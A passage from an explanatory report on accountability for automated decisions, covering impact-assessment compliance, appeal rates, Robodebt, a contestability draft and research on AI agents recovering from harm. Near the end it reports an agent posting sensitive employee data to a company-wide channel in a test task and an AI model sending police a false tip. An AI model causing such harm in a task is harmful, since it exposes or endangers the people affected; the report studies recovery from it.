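In a newsletter reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the comptroller's office explained that the department had trouble identifying violations when employers didn't disclose their use of AI or post an audit. An employer that ignores the law completely is therefore harder to catch than one that publishes a poor audit, and almost any law of this kind would have the same problem.

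The city has a similar problem with its own systems. Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026) reports on a later audit, in which the comptroller noted that the city relies on its agencies to report which AI tools they use. The city replied that its latest annual report listed a record number of tools. That is progress, but it doesn't show how many tools went unreported.

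### European organisations

European organisations don't have to publish their data protection impact assessments (DPIAs), so outsiders can't count how many exist, but interviews offer a partial view. *Assessing High-risk Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a report by the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA), draws on 38 interviews with experts and with organisations that build or use AI in Germany, Ireland, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden. The interviews covered AI in asylum, education, employment, policing and public benefits.

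None of the organisations assessed fundamental rights in a structured way. They focused on data protection, technical problems, and legal or business risks, and some also looked for bias. Nobody interviewed about public benefits mentioned the right to social security and social assistance, the right that stopping a housing benefit affects most directly. One supplier said its customers hadn't shown enough interest in fundamental rights to justify writing internal guidelines.

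The interviews took place between summer 2024 and early 2025, before the fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) was compulsory, so these organisations weren't breaking that rule. Thirty-eight interviews can't establish a compliance rate, but they suggest that legal duties influence what organisations examine, since the organisations paid most attention to data protection, where the law already required an assessment. They also suggest that a city could conscientiously complete a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) and barely consider evictions.

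### Assessments that changed something

If an assessment was clearly required, its absence proves neglect. Completion alone doesn't show that an assessment influenced the decision, because the organisation might have made the same decision without it. This caveat also applies to the few documented cases in which a decision changed.

The American deadline came closest to stopping projects, at the Departments of Veterans Affairs and Labor. The threat of having to stop probably mattered more than anything an assessor wrote, and the departments may already have been planning to retire some of the systems they withdrew. Even so, a rule that led an agency to withdraw a system it couldn't justify would have protected people.

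Facebook removed pages and accounts linked to Myanmar's military, including its commander-in-chief's. Metcalf and colleagues attribute the removals to both public pressure and the human-rights assessment, and nobody can separate their effects. The assessment also came too late to protect the people who had already fled.

One organisation FRA interviewed used software to assess children's reading, and realised that the software might underrate children who spoke another language at home. It asked the supplier to adjust the texts and to let schools register these pupils as second-language learners. An employer in the same study measured its system's bias by age and gender, which raised awareness but led to no new processes, measures or policies. The reading case suggests that noticing a specific harm can be enough to prompt action when somebody knows what to ask the supplier for.

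The best evidence of influence comes from an audit that no law required. *Gender Shades*, a study led by Joy Buolamwini, found that commercial facial recognition products were least accurate for women with dark skin. A year later, she and Deborah Raji compared the audited products with others that the study hadn't covered. The audited products were significantly less biased, as Metcalf and colleagues recount. The comparison group makes this stronger evidence than a before-and-after comparison alone, although the researchers hadn't chosen the audited companies at random. The evidence supports publishing results that outsiders can check more than it supports asking companies to assess themselves.

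An assessment can also make a decision worse. Environmental risk assessments helped set limits on lead exposure that regulators considered acceptable, and later research found that those levels had harmed children's thinking and behaviour. If the city's assessment called a 5% risk of eviction "low", officials might suspend payments more confidently than they would have without it.

### What goes with better compliance

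Nobody has compared similar laws that differ in only one feature, so the effect of each feature is uncertain. The records still give some indication of which features matter.

Barring the use of non-compliant systems has the clearest results. American agencies that had to comply or stop using their systems withdrew some of them, whereas Canada's early scheme produced five assessments and no disciplinary action. But a bar gives organisations a strong reason to argue that their systems are exempt, so somebody outside the benefits office should decide whether the agent needs an assessment.

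A public register helps outsiders notice contradictions, as it did with NASA. It works only if it lists systems that lack an assessment as well as those that have one. The city could compile this list from its purchasing records and software accounts instead of asking each office what it uses.

Violations must be detected before they can be penalized. New York's law had fines from the start, but the department found one violation, so an employer that disclosed nothing had little reason to fear a fine. Random inspections would probably do more than a larger fine, because they would also reach employers that disclose nothing.

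Naming a responsible official seems useful mainly alongside the other features, because the official needs to know about the duty and somebody has to notice when the assessment is late. For the benefits agent, the city could make the payment system reject any suspension from an agent without a current entry in the register. The official would then hear about a missing assessment the same day, while the households were still receiving their money.

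## Whether recourse reaches the people affected

Even a city that completes every assessment on time will sometimes stop the wrong family's benefit. The family then has to get through five steps to put things right, and it can get stuck at any of them:

1. It has to learn that the city has stopped the payment, and why.
2. It has to find out where to contest the decision.
3. It needs standing, which means that the rules allow it to complain. A tenant has standing, but her landlord probably doesn't.
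4. Somebody competent has to review the case before the damage spreads.
5. The city has to restore what the family lost, or compensate it.

If nine in ten of the households that reached each step got past it, only 59% would get through all five (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59). That would be three or four of the six wrongly flagged households, even though no single step would look like a failure in the city's statistics.

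Published work on AI agents rarely describes recourse. *When Agents Act Unwatched* reviewed 63 public documents, mostly research papers. Forty clearly described how an agent uses its tools, and 37 described how someone could monitor or trace what it did. Only two clearly described a way to repair an action's effects. Only one described how a person could challenge an action and get a review, and it concerned AI systems in general rather than agents.

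The sample wasn't random, one person did the coding, and companies may have unpublished complaints procedures. Still, 30 of the documents clearly acknowledged effects on third parties, and they rarely offered those people a way to seek a remedy.

### Alice's suspended account

A complaints route offers little protection if the organisation can change it after the harm. *Contestability Bindings for Authorized Agent Actions* (Pinto, 2026) proposes locking in the route before the action. The paper is an internet draft, a working document for the body that develops internet standards. It is the work of one independent researcher, not a standard, and it expires on 2 March 2027.

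In Pinto's example, a platform authorises an AI agent to suspend the account of a user called Alice. The agent has a valid, signed permission, and the software that suspends the account produces a valid receipt. Neither record has to include where Alice can complain, the deadline, the rules that would apply, or whether a complaint would pause the suspension.

Pinto would have the platform settle these points before it suspends her:

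- the forum that will receive her complaint, with its address and the digital key it signs with;
- who may complain, and under what procedure;
- the deadline, and the event that starts the clock;
- whether a complaint pauses anything;
- how someone in Alice's position can get hold of all this.

The platform signs the list, and the permission to suspend Alice includes the list's fingerprint, the same kind of short code that protects an audit log. The software that suspends the account can also sign a record that it checked this exact list first. If the platform later switches to a friendlier forum or cuts the deadline from 30 days to five, the new list won't match the fingerprint in the permission. The fingerprints also cover the text of the rules, not just its web address, because the platform could change the page at that address.

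A platform could also name a tribunal that has never heard of it. To claim that the tribunal has agreed, the platform needs the tribunal's signature, either for this suspension or in advance for a class of suspensions.

If Alice can reach the complaints page only by logging in, suspending her account also stops her from contesting the suspension. A system described as giving affected people access would therefore need at least one route that doesn't depend solely on the suspended account, such as a code sent separately. The benefits office could easily make the same mistake by taking appeals only through an online account that it closes when a claim stops.

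Pinto protects the deadline in a similar way. Alice's time has to run from an event that someone can authenticate, such as the delivery of the notice, so the platform can't shorten it just by claiming that it notified her earlier.

Under the draft, a complaint can also lead the system to hold an action that hasn't happened yet, or to stop one that has from becoming final. The software that would apply the hold or stop has to be set up for this in advance. For the 40 households, a hold would probably be the most valuable part of the scheme because their rent would continue to be paid, but it would work only if the city's letter arrived before the payment stopped. Pinto also warns that automatic holds would let people block urgent actions with complaints that take little effort to make.

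Pinto acknowledges that the signatures don't show that the forum is fair, independent or affordable, or that it still answers complaints. A signed notice may never have left the server, and even a delivery receipt doesn't show that Alice read it. The rules on standing could exclude the person the action hurts most. A pause also doesn't remedy any loss Alice has already suffered.

The checking software would report these matters separately instead of giving a single "yes". For example, if the platform had chosen the forum by itself, the result would be "unilateral", however many valid signatures there were.

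The tests so far mainly check whether separate programs verify the signatures in the same way. Pinto controlled those tests, which provide no evidence from real use. The benefits office could adopt the best ideas without cryptography by printing the deadline and how to appeal on a letter, and by accepting appeals by phone.

### How many people appeal

Most people don't appeal, even when they have a formal right to. Some of the best figures come from American health insurance, where insurers often have to approve treatment in advance. *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), from the health-policy research organisation KFF, covers the private plans that many older Americans use instead of traditional Medicare. The insurers fully or partly denied 4.1 million requests in 2024. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of the denials,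 and 80.7% of those appeals succeeded at least in part.

That comes to roughly 470,000 appeals and 380,000 changed decisions, while about 3.6 million denials went unchallenged. The share of unchallenged denials that were wrong is probably below 80.7%, because people with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, and some appeals may succeed only because the doctor adds a missing document. But if even one in ten of the unchallenged denials was wrong, about 360,000 mistakes went uncorrected, nearly as many as the decisions that appeals changed.

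An appeal's success also depends heavily on what the insurer denied. PALTmed's *OIG Report Finds Medicare Advantage Plans Overturned 95 Appealed SNF Admission Denials* (2026) summarises a review by the federal inspector general (HHS OIG) of requests for admission to nursing facilities. HHS OIG's own page, *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials*, treats the high overturn rate as a reason for concern about the initial denials. Appeals over long-term care hospitals succeeded much less often, according to HHS OIG's *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care*.

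The table adds figures from KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026), which covers insurance sold through the federal website HealthCare.gov, and from the British government's *Tribunal Statistics Quarterly April to June 2026*.

| Decision | Denials appealed | Appeals that changed the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage: approval for treatment, 2024 | 11.5% | 80.7% |
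| Medicare Advantage: nursing facility, June 2024 | 18% | 95% |
| Medicare Advantage: long-term care hospital, June 2024 | – | 36% |
| Traditional Medicare: approval for treatment, 2022 | 6.4% | 28.7% |
| HealthCare.gov plans: in-network bills after treatment, 2024 | Under 1% | About a third |
| British social security: cases decided at a hearing, April–June 2026 | – | 60% |

Many people don't know their rights. In a 2023 KFF survey, 40% of consumers believed they could legally take a health insurance denial to a government agency or an independent medical expert, and 51% weren't sure. Customers of the HealthCare.gov plans took about 4% of their rejected appeals to an outside reviewer.

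Medicare Advantage doesn't leave that step to the patient. If an insurer rejects an appeal, the case goes to an independent reviewer automatically, which doesn't happen in HealthCare.gov plans or in Medicaid managed care, the private plans for people on low incomes. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) reports that large insurers reversed 67% of appealed denials in Medicare Advantage in 2025, compared with 47% in Medicaid managed care and 43% in HealthCare.gov plans. (The 67% covers only the largest insurers and non-urgent requests, so it doesn't show a fall from 80.7%.)

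The inspector general has suggested that insurers may review an appeal more carefully when they know an outsider will see any rejection. That seems plausible, but the three markets differ in many other ways.

At the Medicare Advantage appeal rate of 11.5%, about 36 of the 312 households the benefits office wrongly flags each year would appeal, and the other 276 would lose the money. The actual appeal rate would probably be higher, since few people can ignore a missing rent payment.

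Families that do appeal may wait a long time. According to the Institute for Fiscal Studies analysis *What is driving increases in tribunal backlogs?*, British social security appeals took 35 weeks on average in early 2026, up from 18 in early 2013. In the second quarter of 2026, the tribunal received 55% more of these cases than a year earlier but resolved only 9% more, and open cases were up 63%. A family that lost €600 a month would be about €4,800 short after 35 weeks.

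### Whether the reviewer catches the mistake

European law gives people some rights to a human reviewer and an explanation. Under Article 22 of the GDPR, people have a right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects. Organisations can still make such decisions if a contract requires it, if the person explicitly consents, or if a law allows it with suitable safeguards. In the contract and consent cases, the person can demand human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

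The city could argue that Article 22 doesn't apply because an official approves each suspension. The EU's Court of Justice made this argument harder to win in 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It ruled that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if someone else "draws strongly" on that score.

Article 86 of the AI Act covers decisions in most listed high-risk uses, including benefits, even when they aren't solely automated. If a decision has legal or similarly significant effects, someone who believes it has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights can ask the deployer to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The article doesn't entitle them to a review or a reversal. Both rights, like the review rights in Colorado, belong to the person the decision is about, so the landlord has neither.

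Human review also offers little recourse if the reviewer defers to the software. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies and compared them with research on how people use automated advice. He concluded that people mostly cannot provide the oversight these policies require, and that the requirement can make a faulty system seem acceptable.

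Some field evidence is more encouraging. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied a child-welfare hotline in Pennsylvania where a technical fault had produced some wrong risk scores. Staff were less likely to follow a recommendation when the displayed score was wrong. They had other information about the families, which probably helped.

*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands. They found no sign that people trusted an algorithm's advice more than the same advice from a human expert. In one experiment, participants were more willing to follow advice that matched a stereotype, whether it came from an algorithm or a human. Civil servants in a later experiment didn't show this pattern. The researchers suspect that a recent Dutch scandal over childcare benefits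 had made officials more alert to discrimination.

Together, these studies suggest that a reviewer's information matters at least as much as their authority. An official who approves the weekly list may see little beyond the agent's flags, whereas one who hears an appeal also sees the letter from the tenant's old employer. The city could make better use of the tenant's evidence by having the reviewer read it before seeing the flag.

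### Advice on how to get a different decision

Computer scientists use "algorithmic recourse" in a narrower sense, for advice on what a person could change to get a better decision. Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2019), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, treat this as a search for the cheapest change that works:

minimise cost(a), subject to f(x + a) = approve, with a in A(x)

Here x is the information about the person, a is a change to it, and f is the decision rule. A(x) is the set of changes open to that person, so it can include paying off a debt but not becoming younger. For a rejected loan applicant, the search might find that reducing card debt by €500 would change the decision. If it finds no such change, the applicant has no way to earn a different decision.

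This advice can help when the rule is sound and the data are correct, but it could do real damage in the benefits office. Suppose the agent flags anyone whose payroll income exceeds their declared income by more than €100 a month. A tenant has truthfully declared €1,200, but the payroll file shows €1,500 because it still includes a job she has left. The smallest change that clears the flag is to declare another €200, which would be a lie. The formula takes the rule as given, so its advice is to change the declaration when the city should correct its record.

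Honest advice can also fail. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2021) point out in *Algorithmic Recourse* that changing one thing in real life often changes others, so advice that works in the formula may fail in practice. For example, someone who takes a second job to qualify for a loan may then have to pay for childcare. The lender may also have replaced its model by the time the applicant has followed the advice.

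### Robodebt

In Australia's Robodebt scheme, people won individual appeals while the government kept using the same faulty method on other people. From 2015 to 2019, the government compared benefit records with annual income figures from the tax office. It often divided a person's yearly income by 26 and treated the result as their income for every fortnight.

Suppose someone earned A$13,000 in the first half of the year, then lost their job and claimed benefits in the second half. Averaging that income over the year made it look as if they had earned A$500 in every fortnight on benefits and hidden it. They then had to disprove the debt, sometimes with payslips several years old.

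In March 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard such appeals, ruled that averaging alone couldn't establish a debt. The government didn't challenge this in a higher court, and the tribunal didn't publish decisions at that level, so other people with the same problem were unlikely to learn of the ruling. The government kept using the method until November 2019, when it conceded a Federal Court case that Deanna Amato had brought over her own debt.

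The Federal Court later found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million of it from 381,000 of them. In its 2023 report, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". The government refunded the money, and in 2025 it agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation, nearly six years after conceding the case.

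Robodebt is strong evidence against relying on individual appeals to correct a system. The benefits office could do better by reopening every suspension based on the same evidence whenever one appeal proves that evidence wrong. To do this, it has to record which file led to each flag before it stops the payments.

### Undoing a command and undoing its consequences

A family that wins its appeal may still be worse off. Suppose it borrowed €600 at 4% a month to cover each of two missed rent payments, and its landlord charged €40 for paying late. When it repays the loans at the end of the second month, it owes €72 in interest. The city's back payment of €1,200 leaves the family €112 short, although the benefits system records the mistake as fully corrected.

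*When Agents Act Unwatched* makes the same distinction for agents in general, arguing that organisations should describe "undo" in terms of consequences as well as commands. Restoring a file on one computer doesn't withdraw a copy already sent to customers. Retrying the task can repeat the harm, so it isn't recovery either.

Li, CH-Wang and colleagues (*Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents*, 2026) tested whether agents could get better at repairing harm they had caused. They asked 20 people with programming skills to compare recovery plans and explain their choices. They drew up eight criteria from the answers, including speed, likelihood of success, side harms and respect for the user's choices. They then collected 1,130 comparisons of pairs of plans from a larger group. People generally preferred fast, narrowly targeted plans to thorough ones, though communication and user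 choice mattered more in settings such as mental health support.

The researchers also built 50 test tasks that start after an agent has done something harmful. In one, the agent has posted a file with sensitive employee information in a company-wide chat channel instead of the accounting team's private one. A good recovery involves deleting the message, checking who still has access, sharing the file in the right place and telling the people concerned.

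The underlying agent was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is no longer a leading model. For the improved versions, a language model proposed ten recovery plans and a second model picked one. When the second model was trained on the human comparisons, people preferred the agent's recovery to the ordinary agent's about 67% of the time, a gain of 120 points on a chess-style rating scale. When the second model had only the written criteria, they preferred it about 61% of the time, a gain of 75 points.

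These gains are useful, but they measure which recovery people preferred, not how much harm remained. Deleting the message doesn't help if a colleague has already read the salaries. Li and colleagues acknowledge that some harm is irreversible, and in their tests the harm has already been detected. In the Philadelphia case, where an AI model sent police a false tip, detection alone took ten weeks.

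People also disagreed about what a good recovery is. When two people judged the same pair of plans, their agreement was only 0.15, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They were also judging plans for somebody else's problem. A benefits manager might be satisfied with a quick reinstatement, but a tenant in debt may care more about the interest and a letter to her landlord. An agent that learns from average preferences could easily choose the plan the manager would prefer.

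### What planning beforehand can change

Some kinds of recourse are available only if somebody arranges them before the action. The city can't keep a payment going during an appeal if it has stopped paying, and it can't trace a shared error if it never recorded which file each flag used. Alice can't use a second way into the complaints process if the platform creates it after her deadline.

Planning for fast appeals can also make it affordable to keep paying households while they appeal. Suppose the city did this and all 40 households appealed. If appeals took two months, the city would pay up to €40,800 to the 34 correctly flagged households and might struggle to recover it. If appeals took five days, it would pay them about €3,400. The city would need trained reviewers ready before the agent started, and it might lose some of the savings it hoped for, but no household would lose its rent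 money while waiting for an appeal.

Nobody seems to have compared the same agent with and without recourse planned in advance by its deployer, so the size of the benefit is uncertain, but there are good reasons to expect one. Robodebt continued for more than two years after a tribunal member identified the error, partly because nothing required the government to apply the result of one person's successful appeal to everyone else. The Medicare Advantage figures are also consistent with the idea that automatic outside review makes organisations take appeals more seriously.

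*When Agents Act Unwatched* recommends deciding in advance whether the organisation could reverse, pause or compensate for each class of action, and checking more carefully before taking actions it couldn't repair. After a housing suspension, the city can make the missed payment later and compensate the family for the interest, but it can't restore a lost tenancy. For the family with the eviction hearing, the only recourse likely to save the tenancy is a phone call before the payment stops.
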